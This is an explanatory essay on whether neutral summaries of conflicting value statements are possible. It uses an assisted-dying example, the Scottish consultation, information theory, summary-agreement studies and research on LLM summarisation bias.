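# Whether a neutral summary of conflicting value statements is possible

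## What does it mean to summarise conflicting value statements neutrally?

A value statement is something a person says about what is good, right or important. For example, "People should control their own death" is a value statement, while "the Scottish Parliament asked the public about assisted dying in 2024" is a statement of fact. When many people make value statements about the same question, they usually disagree, and the officials or companies who asked for their views can rarely read every response, so someone has to summarise them. The people whose statements go into a summary are its contributors. The summariser is the person or language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, that writes it. As a first rough definition, a neutral summary favours no contributor's view over another's, but it is hard to say what counts as favouring.

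### Who writes these summaries

Governments write many summaries of conflicting value statements. In a public consultation, officials invite anyone to comment on a proposal and then publish an account of the answers. The United Kingdom runs about 500 consultations a year. Analysing the responses by hand can take months and cost up to £100,000 per consultation, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a page from the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, the British government unit behind an AI tool called Consult. An official review of the water sector drew more than 50,000 responses. Consult sorted them into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

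According to the same announcement, the tool is at least as accurate as people. Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison overstates the tool's advantage, since matching either of two groups is easier than matching a specific one. The gap is smaller on a standard agreement score from 0 to 1. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

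Canada's federal industry department, ISED, used LLMs to help summarise responses to its October 2025 consultation on a national AI strategy. Some 11,300 participants submitted 64,600 responses. Four LLMs searched these for common themes, and human reviewers checked the results. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026) credits this method with "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time".

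Citizens' assemblies work on a smaller scale. Organisers pick residents by lot so that the group resembles the population, and the members hear evidence, debate it and agree on recommendations. *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, from DemocracyNext, counts over 1,000 such deliberative processes worldwide and describes them as slow and hard to scale. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out in *Position* that a typical assembly has 50 to 200 members. They want to use AI to open deliberation to thousands of people, with LLMs doing the reading and condensing that would otherwise need teams of trained facilitators.

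AI developers have also begun to collect public views on how their systems should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked rival chatbot answers and explained their rankings. A reasoning model and a researcher then separately proposed changes to the company's written rules for its models, based on where participants' views differed from those rules. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* is based on 80,508 interviews with users of its model Claude. Claude conducted the interviews, sorted the answers and picked out quotations. LLMs now do this work mainly because no team of human readers could get through that much material in a reasonable time.

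### Reports and collective statements

A summary of a disagreement can be either a report or a collective statement. In a report, the summariser says who holds which views, without attributing any of them to the group as a whole. Most accounts of public consultations are reports. In a collective statement, the summariser writes on behalf of the whole group ("we recommend that..."), as a citizens' assembly does when it presents its conclusions to a parliament.

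Summarising views and deciding between them are less distinct than they seem. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024), the philosophers Lazar and Manuali observe that summarising involves selecting some points and grouping similar views. If the summariser continues until a single view is left, the summary has become a decision procedure that, like a voting rule, turns many inputs into one output. An LLM can also write a new option that none of the contributors proposed, whereas a vote only settles which option on the ballot has the most support. Lazar and Manuali describe a 2023 project in which participants rated one another's statements, an LLM summarised the statements that divided them least, and the model then drafted policies from that summary. They would keep LLMs out of formal democratic decisions but see a use for them in informal public debate.

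### Selection, framing and weighting

Whichever type they are writing, summarisers make three kinds of choice.

Selection is the choice of which points to include in the summary. The Canadian exercise included 32 papers from an expert task force, which ISED summarised by the same method as the public responses. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) gave all 32 to two commercial AI systems and compared the results with the official text. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and hurt domestic firms. Geist found that this dispute was largely absent from the government's version, which presented trust as an agreed objective. The comparison shows that the papers contained the dispute, but it does not prove that anyone at ISED removed it on purpose, because Geist had explicitly asked his systems for areas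 of disagreement.

Framing is the choice of words, labels, groupings and order used to present the selected points. In Anthropic's study, for example, Claude grouped each person under one main hope for AI but under every concern the person voiced. Someone who hoped for both better work and more time with family therefore counts once, under the hope Claude judged to be the main one, while someone with two concerns counts twice.

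Weighting is the choice of how much space or emphasis each view gets. The Canadian summary uses phrases such as "strongly emphasized" and gives almost no figures for how many people held a view, so the technology news site BetaKit made its own count. Its article *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* found words about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. The measure is crude, because a contributor who dismisses a worry about privacy still uses the word "privacy", but it shows readers roughly how often each subject came up, which the official summary does not.

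LLMs are known to give some views too little weight when they summarise. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had several models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. In every model's summaries, contributors who believed they held a minority view were represented less well than the other contributors.

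### One hundred statements on assisted dying

Suppose 100 people each make one statement about assisted dying, meaning a law that lets terminally ill adults end their lives with medical help. The summary can be at most 100 words long.

| Group | Contributors | View |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | In favour, because people should control their own death |
| B | 5 | In favour, but only if palliative care comes first |
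| C | 25 | Against, because taking life is wrong |
| D | 10 | Against, because disabled and old people would be pressured |

Here is one summary:

> Contributors favour assisted dying by almost two to one, 65 to 35. The great majority of supporters, 60 people, say people should control their own death. No other reason, on either side, drew even half as many. Another five are in favour provided palliative care comes first. Only a minority objects: 25 believe taking life is wrong, and ten worry about pressure on disabled and old people.

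And here is another:

> Contributors disagree sharply about assisted dying. Ten warn that disabled and old people would face pressure, 25 hold that taking life is wrong, and another five would accept assisted dying only if palliative care comes first. Four in ten contributors thus oppose it or attach a condition, for three different reasons. The other 60 all favour it for the same reason, that people should control their own death.

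Both summaries give correct numbers and mention all four groups. A minister who read only the first would probably think the question nearly settled, while one who read only the second would expect a fight. The opponents are more prominent in the second because it puts them first and uses "warn" where the first uses "concerns". They don't get more space, since both summaries are 71 words long and each gives seven words to group C's view and ten to group D's. The split depends on where the five people in group B are counted. It is 65 to 35 if they are counted with the supporters, and 60 to 40 if they are counted with everyone who has a reservation. The first summariser also chose to compare numbers of people, while the second chose to compare numbers of reasons.

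A collective statement would be harder still. "We support assisted dying once good palliative care is available" might satisfy group B and much of group A, but the 25 people who think taking life is wrong could not sign it.

### The same thing in Scotland

A real case like the example arose in the summer of 2024, when a committee of the Scottish Parliament invited comments on an assisted dying bill through a short survey on the bill as a whole and a longer form about its details. The official analysis, the Scottish Parliament's *Assisted Dying for Terminally Ill Adults (Scotland) Bill*, covers 21,056 answers on whether people supported the bill. In the short survey 74% supported it, while 93% of those who answered on the long form were against. Combined, 51% were for and 49% against. The analysts warned readers not to treat any of these figures as a measure of public opinion, since respondents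 had selected themselves, some may have answered twice, and there was strong evidence of organised campaigns.

Both sides wrote summaries anyway. FATE, which campaigns for the change, begins *Assisted Dying for the Terminally Ill (Scotland) Bill* by saying that "an overwhelming majority of Scots" want it. FATE cites the 74% and discounts the 93%, saying that nearly three quarters of the long forms came from outside Scotland. In The Christian Institute's *Limited support for divisive Scots assisted suicide Bill*, the "overwhelming majority" is the 93%, described as people who "took the time" to answer fully. STV News reported the same data under the headline *Opinions split as 20000 people have their say*.

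The percentages in these accounts are correct, but the writers' use of them varies in quality. FATE's opening claim goes beyond framing, because responses from a self-selected group cannot show what most Scots want. Its point about geography is also weaker than it sounds, because 89% of the people living in Scotland who filled in the long form were strongly opposed. The Christian Institute puts the combined result at 49% to 48%, while the official figure is 51% to 49%. Both are right, because the institute counted only full support and strong opposition, while the official analysts also counted people who leaned one way or the other.

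Even the name of the subject is disputed. Some opponents told the committee that "assisted dying" was a euphemism for assisted suicide. The mental health charity SANE objected to the word "suicide", which it thought insensitive and a disservice to suicide prevention. A summariser has to name the subject somehow, and a long neutral-sounding paraphrase would take up much of a 100-word summary.

### Three positions

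One response to cases like these is that neutrality is impossible. Shortening means leaving things out, and the statements contain no rule about what to leave out, so the summariser has to supply one, and every rule helps somebody. Allocating space by headcount helps group A, while giving each distinct reason equal space helps group B, whose five members hold one of the four reasons. *Democracy's Compression Problem*, an August 2026 essay by the governance scholar Beth Simone Noveck for Reboot Democracy, makes a version of this point, that every act of compression determines what becomes visible. On this view, a summariser who claims to have been neutral has either not noticed or not disclosed which group the rule favoured.

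Others hold that neutrality is possible relative to a stated standard, because people call a summary biased or unbiased by comparing it with some standard. Suppose the summariser announces in advance that each group will get space in proportion to its size. Group A should then get about 43 of the 71 words in each summary above. It got 26 in the first and 17 in the second, so both summaries fail. If the announced rule is instead to state every distinct reason once, with the number of people who gave it, both summaries pass.

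The Scottish Parliament told people in its call for views that the exercise would not establish which side was larger and that all ways of responding would get equal weighting. Its summary of the short survey has ten quotations from supporters and eight from opponents, though supporters outnumbered opponents almost three to one. That split doesn't reflect the numbers on each side, but it fits well with the stated aim of letting members of the parliament hear the broadest span of views. However, somebody still had to choose that aim, and people who would have done better under a different one may not accept that it was neutral.

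The remaining position is that neutrality is a matter of degree. A third summary of the 100 statements might read, "Contributors want assisted dying because people should control their own death." It is true of 60 people and ignores the other 40. Most readers would call it less neutral than either of the longer summaries, even without knowing what a perfectly neutral one would look like. Someone who thinks perfect neutrality is impossible can agree, and might add only that the word "neutral" overstates what a summary can achieve. The idea of degrees is harder to apply to the two 71-word summaries, which lean in opposite directions. If we cannot say which of them is more neutral, then comparing degrees of neutrality will rule out the worst summaries but leave open the choice among the rest.

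## Why must every summary choose what to keep?

Written out in steps, the argument that no summary can be neutral goes like this:

1. A summary is shorter than the statements it summarises, so it leaves something out.
2. Deciding what to leave out takes a criterion, meaning some rule about what matters.
3. The statements do not supply that rule, so the summariser has to bring one from outside.
4. Every rule works out better for some contributors than for others.
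5. A summary that works out better for some contributors than for others is not neutral.
6. So no summary is neutral.

### Who decides what matters

A text by one author usually contains clues about what matters in it. The author repeats the main point, puts it in a heading or writes "above all" in front of it. In *Automatic summarising*, the computer scientist Sparck Jones (1998) called it "text extraction" when a program follows such clues and copies out the passages they mark. In "fact extraction", also Sparck Jones's term, the designers decide beforehand what kind of fact they want, and the program leaves out everything else, however much the author cared about it.

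The clues help less when a hundred people write separately. Each person can mark what matters most in their own statement, but nobody has ranked the statements against one another. In the assisted dying example, the ten people in group D think the main issue is pressure on disabled and old people, and the 25 in group C think it is the wrongness of taking life. If there is room for only one of these points, the summariser can't tell from the statements which to include. Organisers could ask contributors to rate each other's statements, but someone would still have to decide how to combine the ratings.

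Sparck Jones thought the rule should come from the summary's purpose, meaning the situation it is for, its audience and how they will use it. A party manager who wants to predict a vote needs the split between the sides, while a lawyer drafting safeguards needs the views of groups B and D. On this view, no summary suits every purpose. Even one that seems only to mirror its source depends on assumptions, such as that its readers know as much about the subject as the original's readers. More than twenty years later, *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020) noted that purpose still got little attention in research on automatic summaries, although Sparck Jones had ranked it the most important factor.

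### Measuring what is lost

Information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages, has a branch for shortening that loses something, called rate-distortion theory. The rate is the amount of information in the shortened version. The distortion is a number for how much is lost when a particular short version stands in for a particular original. The theory then gives the lowest rate at which the average distortion stays within some limit D:

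```
R(D) = the smallest I(X; S) for which the average of d(X, S) is at most D
```

Here X is the original, S is the short version, I(X; S) measures how much S reveals about X, and d is the distortion function, which assigns a loss to each pairing of an original with a short version. Everything on the right-hand side depends on d, which the theory does not supply. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) point out in *The information bottleneck method* that whoever picks d also picks which features of the original count. They conclude that the problem of finding a relevant summary is "not well posed" until someone defines relevance.

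Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, adapt the theory to texts and illustrate it with a toy case. The case has four equally likely four-digit texts, four possible summaries of one to three digits, and a table giving the loss for every pairing. If summaries can be one digit long, the best summariser has an average loss of 0.75. The loss falls to 0.25 with two digits and to zero with three. These figures are exact, but they depend on a table that Arda and Yener made up, and a different table could make different summaries best. For real texts they had to borrow a measure of loss, and they describe the search for the best measure as an active research topic. Researchers usually judge a measure by how well it agrees with human ratings, which helps only as far as people agree with one another.

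The same thing happens with the statements on assisted dying if a summary has room for only two of the four reasons. If the loss is the number of people whose reason is missing, the best pair is A and C, which leaves out only 15 people. If the loss is the number of missing points that parliament could deal with by amending the bill, the best pair is probably B and D, because a law can provide for better palliative care and protection against pressure. The two summaries would have no reason in common, though each would be the best by its own measure.

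Recent tests of LLMs include a choice of this kind. In *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to break long passages into assertions, arrange these from general to detailed, and write multiple-choice questions about each. They measured a summary's loss as the share of those questions that another LLM got wrong using only the summary. Larger models generally lost less for a given length, though in summaries of under about 300 words some small models did about as well. Questions at the same level of detail count equally, and the weight of each level depends on the task. If someone applied the method to the assisted dying statements, a question about what the 60 people in group A want could therefore count as much as one about what the five in group B want. That may be a good way to weight the questions, but others are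 possible.

### One number for a hundred people

The point is easiest to see when the summary has to be a single number. If group B again counts as supporters, and each supporter has the value 1 and each opponent 0, then 65 people are at 1 and 35 are at 0. The summariser has to find the number s closest to all of them.

If the loss is the sum of everyone's distances from s, it equals 65(1 − s) + 35s, or 65 − 30s, and the best choice is s = 1. Squaring each distance before adding makes large distances count for more. The loss is then 65(1 − s)² + 35s², and the best choice is s = 0.65. If only the person furthest from s matters, the loss is the larger of s and 1 − s, and the best choice is s = 0.5.

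| Summary | Total distance | Total squared distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 35 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 45.5 | 22.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 0.5 |

Each row has the lowest figure in one column. In words, the three rows are roughly "contributors support assisted dying", "about two thirds support it" and "contributors are divided". The value 1 would be the same if the split were 51 to 49, and 0.5 would be the same if it were 99 to 1. Counting the five people in group B as opponents would change 0.65 to 0.60 but would not change the other two values.

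In forecasting, too, the best answer depends on how error is measured. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile share price by three forecasters. A statistician who knew the process behind the price always forecast its true average, an optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, with 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist did very slightly better than the statistician on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist did best when error was measured as a proportion of the forecast. Gneiting argues that people who ask for the "best" forecast without defining "best" can't meaningfully evaluate the answers, and that they should either announce the measure of error in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the average.

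That advice applies fairly well to summaries. An official who asks only for "a summary of the responses" lets the summariser choose the measure, but if the official asks for the share of contributors in favour, 0.65 is correct and 1 and 0.5 are wrong.

### What the reader already knows

A natural reply is that a summary should simply keep whatever is most important. Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, tried to define importance mathematically, starting from conditions that any definition should meet. If two points are equally common in the source, the one the reader knows less about is more important. If the reader knows both equally well, the one that is more common in the source is more important. Two technical conditions make the influence of the source and of the reader add up when measured as information, and make the importance of all the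 points sum to 1. Peyrard proved that every formula that meets these conditions has the same form:

```
importance of a point = (1/C) × d^α / k^β
```

In this formula, d is the point's share of the source, k is its share of what the reader already knows, and C is a constant that makes the total equal 1. The exponents α and β set how much weight is given to matching the source and to telling the reader something new, respectively.

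On this account, the best summary is the one whose mix of points is closest to these importance scores. Suppose α and β are both 1, and the hundred statements have two readers. One is a newcomer who knows equally little about all four views. The other is a minister who has heard a lot about personal choice and the wrongness of killing, so groups A and C each make up 45% of what the minister knows, and groups B and D 5% each.

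| Group | Importance for the newcomer | Importance for the minister |
|---|---|---|
| A, control over one's own death | 60% | 27% |
| B, palliative care first | 5% | 20% |
| C, taking life is wrong | 25% | 11% |
| D, pressure on disabled and old people | 10% | 41% |

From the same contributions, the newcomer should get a summary mostly about group A, while the minister should get one that gives the most room to group D, which has only ten members. The exponents also affect how much room each group gets. For the newcomer, raising α from 1 to 2 increases group A's share to 83%, and lowering α to one half reduces the share to 43%. Peyrard calls the reader's knowledge and the choice of what counts as one point "free parameters of the theory". He also notes that when importance is spread evenly over many points, many different summaries are equally good.

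In Peyrard's tests, the formula's rankings of summaries were closer to human judges' rankings than those of any older method he compared it with, but the agreement was modest. For ordinary summaries it was 0.294, compared with 0.225 for the best older method, where 1 means identical rankings. He had set both exponents to 1 and treated single words as points. Better exponents might well bring the formula closer to human judgement, but someone would still have to decide whose judgement it should match.

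### Which statements belong together

Counting how many people make a point requires deciding which statements make the same point. Consult and the Canadian government's LLMs both did this when they sorted responses into themes. A theorem by Satosi Watanabe shows that grouping the statements that have the most in common does not remove the need for a view about what matters.

We can label one statement from each group A, B, C and D, and count membership in each possible subset of the four as a property. A and B then share four properties, because both belong to the pair A and B, the trio A, B and C, the trio A, B and D, and the whole set. Every other pair also shares four. With n objects, any two share 2^(n−2) properties, whatever the objects are. Watanabe called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because by this count a duckling and a swan are as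 similar as two swans.

Hardly anyone accepts that everything is equally similar, so there must be something wrong with the assumptions. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, considers whether the mistake is admitting contrived properties. He shows that several ways of restricting the properties fail. Some leave so many that every pair is still equally similar, and others leave so few that no two things share any. He instead keeps all the properties but lets some count for more. Philosophers disagree about where the weights come from. Nelson Goodman thought they reflect what people find important, while David Lewis thought some properties are more natural than others, whatever anyone thinks of them.

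Another proposal is to weight properties by simplicity. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) gives a property more weight if a shorter computer program can pick out the things that have it, so pairs of things no longer all count as equally similar. Simplicity is attractive because nobody designed it to help either side of a dispute about assisted dying. But what is simple depends partly on the language of description. In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe himself presented the ugly duckling theorem as an example of how conclusions can depend on logic and language.

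The hundred statements can be grouped in at least these ways:

| What counts most | Grouping | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the person is for or against | A and B; C and D | 65 to 35 |
| Whether the reason is a principle or a practical condition | A and C; B and D | 85 to 15 |
| Whether the person would accept the law with no conditions | A; B, C and D | 60 to 40 |

Each row is accurate. A parliament about to vote would want the statements grouped by verdict, while a committee working on amendments might learn more from grouping them by kind of reason. The theorem shows that similarity can't determine the themes until someone, or something, has decided which similarities count. It doesn't show that all groupings are equally good, since sorting the statements by their number of letters would help neither the parliament nor the committee. An LLM that sorts responses into themes also gives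 some similarities more weight than others. It learned these weights from its training text, and contributors usually can't inspect them.

### Can a summariser avoid choosing?

Publishing every statement would avoid choosing what to keep, but with the 50,000 responses to the water review, it would mostly pass the choice on to the reader. A minister who gave up after fifty responses would hear only the views that happened to be listed first. Shortening a list usually loses something, though removing exact repetition is an exception. The hundred statements in the example come in four kinds, so a table with four rows, each with a count, loses only who made each statement and in what order. But people rarely write identical statements, and deciding that two differently worded ones mean the same thing requires a view about which differences matter.

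A more promising way to avoid choosing is to quote some of the statements at random. If the summariser draws ten of the hundred, each contributor has the same one in ten chance of appearing, and nobody's opinion about importance affects the draw. On average the sample will have the same proportions as the whole, but a single draw may not. It has a 58% chance of including nobody from group B and a 33% chance of including nobody from group D. Only about one draw in four includes all four groups. Almost as often, opponents equal or outnumber supporters in the sample, although there are nearly two supporters for every opponent overall.

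Larger samples reduce these errors but make the summary longer. The lottery also needs a rule for what to draw. Drawing people gives group A twelve times as many chances as group B, whereas drawing one of the four reasons gives them the same chance. If a campaign sends in a thousand copies of one letter, as organised campaigns may have done in Scotland, someone has to decide whether to count them as a thousand entries or one. Gong and colleagues used random passages as a comparison when testing how well a model can answer questions from extracts. Adding more random text improved the answers, but the gains levelled off sooner than with extracts chosen using a hierarchy of summaries. That test measured information, however, and a lottery's main attraction is that nobody can steer it, so a summariser who wanted to hide group D could not rely on the draw to do it.

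The remaining escape is a bare count. "65 in favour, 35 against" leaves out every reason anyone gave, so it looks like the most severe summary of all. But if the question was how many contributors were in favour, it leaves out nothing relevant. Tishby and colleagues make this idea general by defining relevance through a second variable, Y, which stands for whatever the reader wants to know. The summariser then looks for the S that makes the following as small as possible:

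```
I(S; X) − β × I(S; Y)
```

The first term is how much of the original the summary still contains, the second is how much it reveals about Y, and β sets their relative weight. *Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (2020) explains that when the summary has to keep all the information about Y, the task is to find a minimal sufficient statistic. That is the shortest summary that gives as much information about Y as the whole original. A hundred yes-or-no answers can take up to 100 bits to record, while the number of yeses takes fewer than seven, but the two are equally good for someone who wants only the total. Likewise, a reader who knows that there are 100 contributors, each at 0 or 1, can recover the exact split from the figure of 0.65.

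The question has to be precise, since "How many are in favour?" leaves unclear whether to include group B. A count is also enough only for the question it answers, so a minister who then asks why 35 people object will have to go back to the statements.

### Needing a criterion and taking a side

Each of these alternatives still needs a criterion. The full list needs an order, the lottery needs a rule for handing out tickets, and the count needs a question that determines what is counted. The first half of the impossibility argument therefore holds up well, except when statements repeat each other or a question needs only part of the material.

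The later steps of the argument go wrong, where it moves from "works out better for some contributors" to "not neutral". Counting votes works out better for the candidate with more votes, but people do not usually think that makes the count biased. They would if the officials checked only one candidate's ballots for errors. Similarly, the rule "give the number on each side" mentions neither side, and if 65 people had opposed assisted dying and 35 had supported it, the same rule would have produced the opposite result. The rule "quote the supporters and count the opponents" treats people differently because of what they believe. Calling both rules biased simply because they are rules ignores the distinction people were trying to make when they asked for a neutral summary.

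A defender of the argument can answer that a rule may be even-handed in form and still be chosen for its effect. The two 71-word summaries used even-handed rules, comparing numbers of people and comparing numbers of reasons, but a summariser who has already read the statements can see which rule will make the opponents look weak. Gneiting's advice to announce the measure in advance makes this harder, but doesn't stop an official who already has a good idea of who will respond. Even when nobody has rigged anything, the five people in group B can accept that headcount was an honest rule and still ask why the summariser preferred it to giving each reason equal space, which would have been just as honest.

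## Do careful readers of the same material produce the same summary?

Every summariser needs a rule for what to keep, but they might all use much the same rule. If careful readers nearly always kept the same points and presented them the same way, officials could tell the five people in group B that anyone else would have written much the same summary. Since at least 1961, researchers have been testing whether readers agree this closely.

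### Choosing sentences

*The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences* (Rath, Resnick and Savage, 1961) compared the sentences people chose as most representative of an article with those chosen by computer programs that looked for frequent words. The people agreed with one another more than chance would produce, but much less than the programs did. Six people each chose 20 sentences from each of ten *Scientific American* articles, and on average all six agreed on only 1.6 of the 20, according to *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries* (Passonneau and Nenkova, 2003).

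This is better than it sounds, because six people rarely all agree. If six people each chose 20 sentences at random from a 100-sentence article, all six would choose the same sentence in about one article out of 150. Two people who picked different sentences making the same point also counted as disagreeing.

When people selected representative sentences from the same article a second time, they agreed with their earlier choices only 55% of the time (Resnick, 1961, *Part II. The reliability of people in selecting sentences*). Resnick concluded that an article probably has no single representative set of sentences, and may have many equally good ones. Two summaries can therefore differ a lot even when their writers have the same values.

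### Counting shared points

People usually summarise in their own words, so Passonneau and Nenkova compared points instead of sentences. Their pyramid method starts with several human summaries of the same material. Annotators break these into points no longer than a clause, and each point gets a weight equal to the number of summaries that contain it. In one case, four people each wrote 100 words about ten news articles on a crisis at Philippine Airlines. The four summaries contained 35 different points:

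| Summaries containing the point | Number of points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | The airline had a debt of over $2 billion |
| 3 | 6 | Its pilots went on strike |
| 2 | 12 | It negotiated with Cathay Pacific for help |
| 1 | 15 | The president rejected a government bailout |

Only two points appear in all four summaries, but by these counts a pair of summaries shares seven points on average, out of about 16 in each.

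The annotators can then score another summary against the pyramid:

```
score = total weight of the summary's points / highest total possible with that many points
```

A summary that made only the four points in the table would have a total weight of 10. The best possible four-point summary would have a weight of 14 (both points of weight 4 and two of weight 3), so the score is 10/14, or 0.71. Many different summaries can get a perfect score. For example, a 16-point summary gets one if it includes the top eight points and any eight of the twelve on the next level, which allows 495 combinations.

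The weights depend on who wrote the summaries. Nenkova and Passonneau, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, collected six more summaries of the airline articles from students with strong verbal skills, then scored each of the original four against the other nine instead of the other three. The ranking of the four reversed. The summary that had ranked first fell from 0.76 to 0.52, and the one that had ranked last rose from 0.43 to 0.63. The summary that had ranked first lacked four facts that many of the new writers included, among them the collapse of the talks with Cathay Pacific.

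A summary's score becomes more stable as it is compared with more reference summaries. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) found that using a single reference ranked the clearly worse of two summaries higher about 8% of the time, and that with four references this practically never happened. It recommends using four or five. But a stable score shows only what writers similar to those who wrote the references would include, and other writers might include different things.

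These experiments used news and science articles, and applying the method to value statements needs care. A point's weight is the number of summarisers who mention it, which may have little to do with how many contributors hold it or how much they care. If nine out of ten summarisers left out group B's condition about palliative care, it would count as a minor detail in the pyramid. The method also deliberately does not score order or wording. The two 71-word summaries of the assisted dying statements share most of their points, so they would probably get similar scores, even though one makes the question look settled and the other explosive.

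### Same themes, different packaging

*The Place of Interrater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (Armstrong et al., 1997) reports a study closer to the case of value statements. Six researchers each identified the themes in the transcript of one focus group discussion. They agreed closely on the basic themes, but each "packaged" them differently.

How analysts package a theme can matter a great deal to a reader who has to act on the summary. Suppose two analysts read the assisted dying statements and both find the worry about pressure on disabled and old people, but one files it under "safeguards the law would need" and the other under "how society values disabled people". A minister who reads the first analysis would probably ask for an amendment, while one who reads the second might wonder whether any amendment could help.

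Six analysts reading one transcript are not much evidence, and they presumably had similar training. Still, the result fits the pyramid studies, in which writers agreed on a core of points and differed on the rest.

### Measuring agreement between coders

Qualitative researchers, who study interviews and other material that does not come as numbers, disagree about what to make of such differences. Some treat them as errors to reduce. They write a codebook, a list of labels with rules for applying them, and have two or more people (coders) label the same material separately. They then measure inter-coder agreement, often with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

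```
kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)
```

Suppose two coders mark which of the hundred statements mention pressure on disabled and old people. Each marks ten, but only five of these are the same. They agree on 90 statements, the five that both marked and the 85 that neither did, so their agreement is 0.90. Chance alone would give 0.82, because both coders leave most statements unmarked. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The simple percentage would overstate how reliably the coders identify this minority view, since each marked only half of the statements the other did.

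Halpin (2024), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, reports that an agreement score of 0.44 counts as "moderate" on a common scale and that some guidelines require at least 0.8. He recommends measuring agreement when people outside the team must be able to apply the codebook and get the same result, as when patient interviews help decide what a clinical trial should measure. If only the people who wrote the codebook agree, he thinks the score risks creating an illusion of rigour.

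Readers can also agree for reasons unrelated to the text. In *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research* (2025), Halpin describes a study of cancer patients in which a medical illustrator often deferred to a senior researcher when they coded interviews together. In another of his projects, team members gave way on one label to win support for another. The final coding in such cases looks unanimous, but someone who sees only the result can't tell how much of the agreement came from the interviews.

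LLMs have made high agreement easy to get. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) used three leading models to sort software developers' survey answers into themes. Their agreement averaged 0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for more than two coders. The figure was that high partly because the researchers had refined, merged or dropped themes on which agreement was low. Models that agree with one another may still disagree with people. Rath and colleagues found that the word-counting programs of 1961 made nearly the same selections as each other, but that these selections agreed very little with the human ones.

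Perfect agreement would show that the coders applied a rule consistently, which is useful to know when a summary reports a count, but it wouldn't show that the rule was fair to the contributors. Two coders could sort the hundred statements by verdict and get 65 to 35, then sort them by kind of reason and get 85 to 15, without disagreeing on any statement either time. Kappa would be 1 in both cases.

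### Themes as the analyst's own work

Other qualitative researchers reject agreement as a goal. In reflexive thematic analysis, developed by Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, the analyst creates themes from the material rather than finding them there. Its proponents, quoted in Glessmer (2026), call the researcher's subjectivity "a resource for research" and say coding can never be accurate because meaning is "not fixed within data". Glessmer, who writes about teaching, adds that mixing this approach with codebooks or consensus coding is incoherent. Some researchers now specify which approach they use. *Plausible Is Not Enough*, an October 2026 study of how developers review AI-written code, calls its method "codebook-based" to distinguish it from reflexive analysis.

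On the reflexive view, six analysts who organize the same transcript in six different ways have not made a mistake. The University of Huddersfield's *Quality and reflexivity* similarly objects that agreement statistics assume, at least implicitly, that one way of coding can be objectively right. It suggests other checks, such as having analysts defend their decisions to a critical panel. Some researchers also ask participants to check their findings.

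Reflexive researchers ask analysts to disclose their position, meaning the background and experience that may affect how they read the material. One such disclosure, from a study of Black Americans' life stories, describes the first author as an Indian American woman in her late twenties who had organised community discussions about race. Another author was a white man in his late sixties who had grown up in a segregated Midwestern city.

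Disclosure gives readers a reason to look for a slant, but they can rarely infer from it how large the slant is or which way it goes. If a hospice doctor summarised the assisted dying statements and disclosed the job, a reader might suspect extra sympathy for group B. But the reader could not work out what a different summariser would have written, and group A could not show that its reason had got too little space. In a public consultation, disclosure also can't replace agreement between analysts on the numbers in a summary. If one analyst reports ten people worried about pressure and another reports 25, a minister needs to know why, and details of the analysts' backgrounds would not settle that.

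### Life stories summarised by language models

*Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring an LLM's tendencies, since it has no personal history to disclose. The study used 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans described their lives as chapters of a book. Three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, summarised each interview five times and listed the person's core values. The researchers ran the models on their own hardware because the interviews were too private to send to a commercial service.

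They first used automatic measures of wording, meaning and emotional tone to see how far each summary departed from the interview, and whether the departures differed by the interviewee's race and gender. They then added a sentence to the instructions saying that the interviewee was, for example, a Black man, and checked whether the list of values changed. The second comparison is more informative because the interview stays the same and only the added sentence differs.

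The summaries reused interviewees' words about equally for every group, but the tone shifted differently. White men's stories became more positive, and the summaries raised their apparent competence the most. Black men's stories became warmer. When the researchers added the label, one model listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. All three models listed self-awareness or personal growth less often for Black men. The researchers made 240 comparisons (20 values for four groups in three models), and about a dozen would look significant by chance at the usual 95% level. A similar shift in all three models is therefore more convincing than a shift in one.

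Three psychology students who already worked with the interviews read eight of them in full and rated the summaries for accuracy, warmth and stereotyping. They found racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black people's stories, and more gender stereotypes in summaries of men's stories than of women's. They also noticed that the models passed over painful events, such as a brother's death. Their ratings were identical 58% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.44, so even trained readers who knew the interviews well agreed only moderately.

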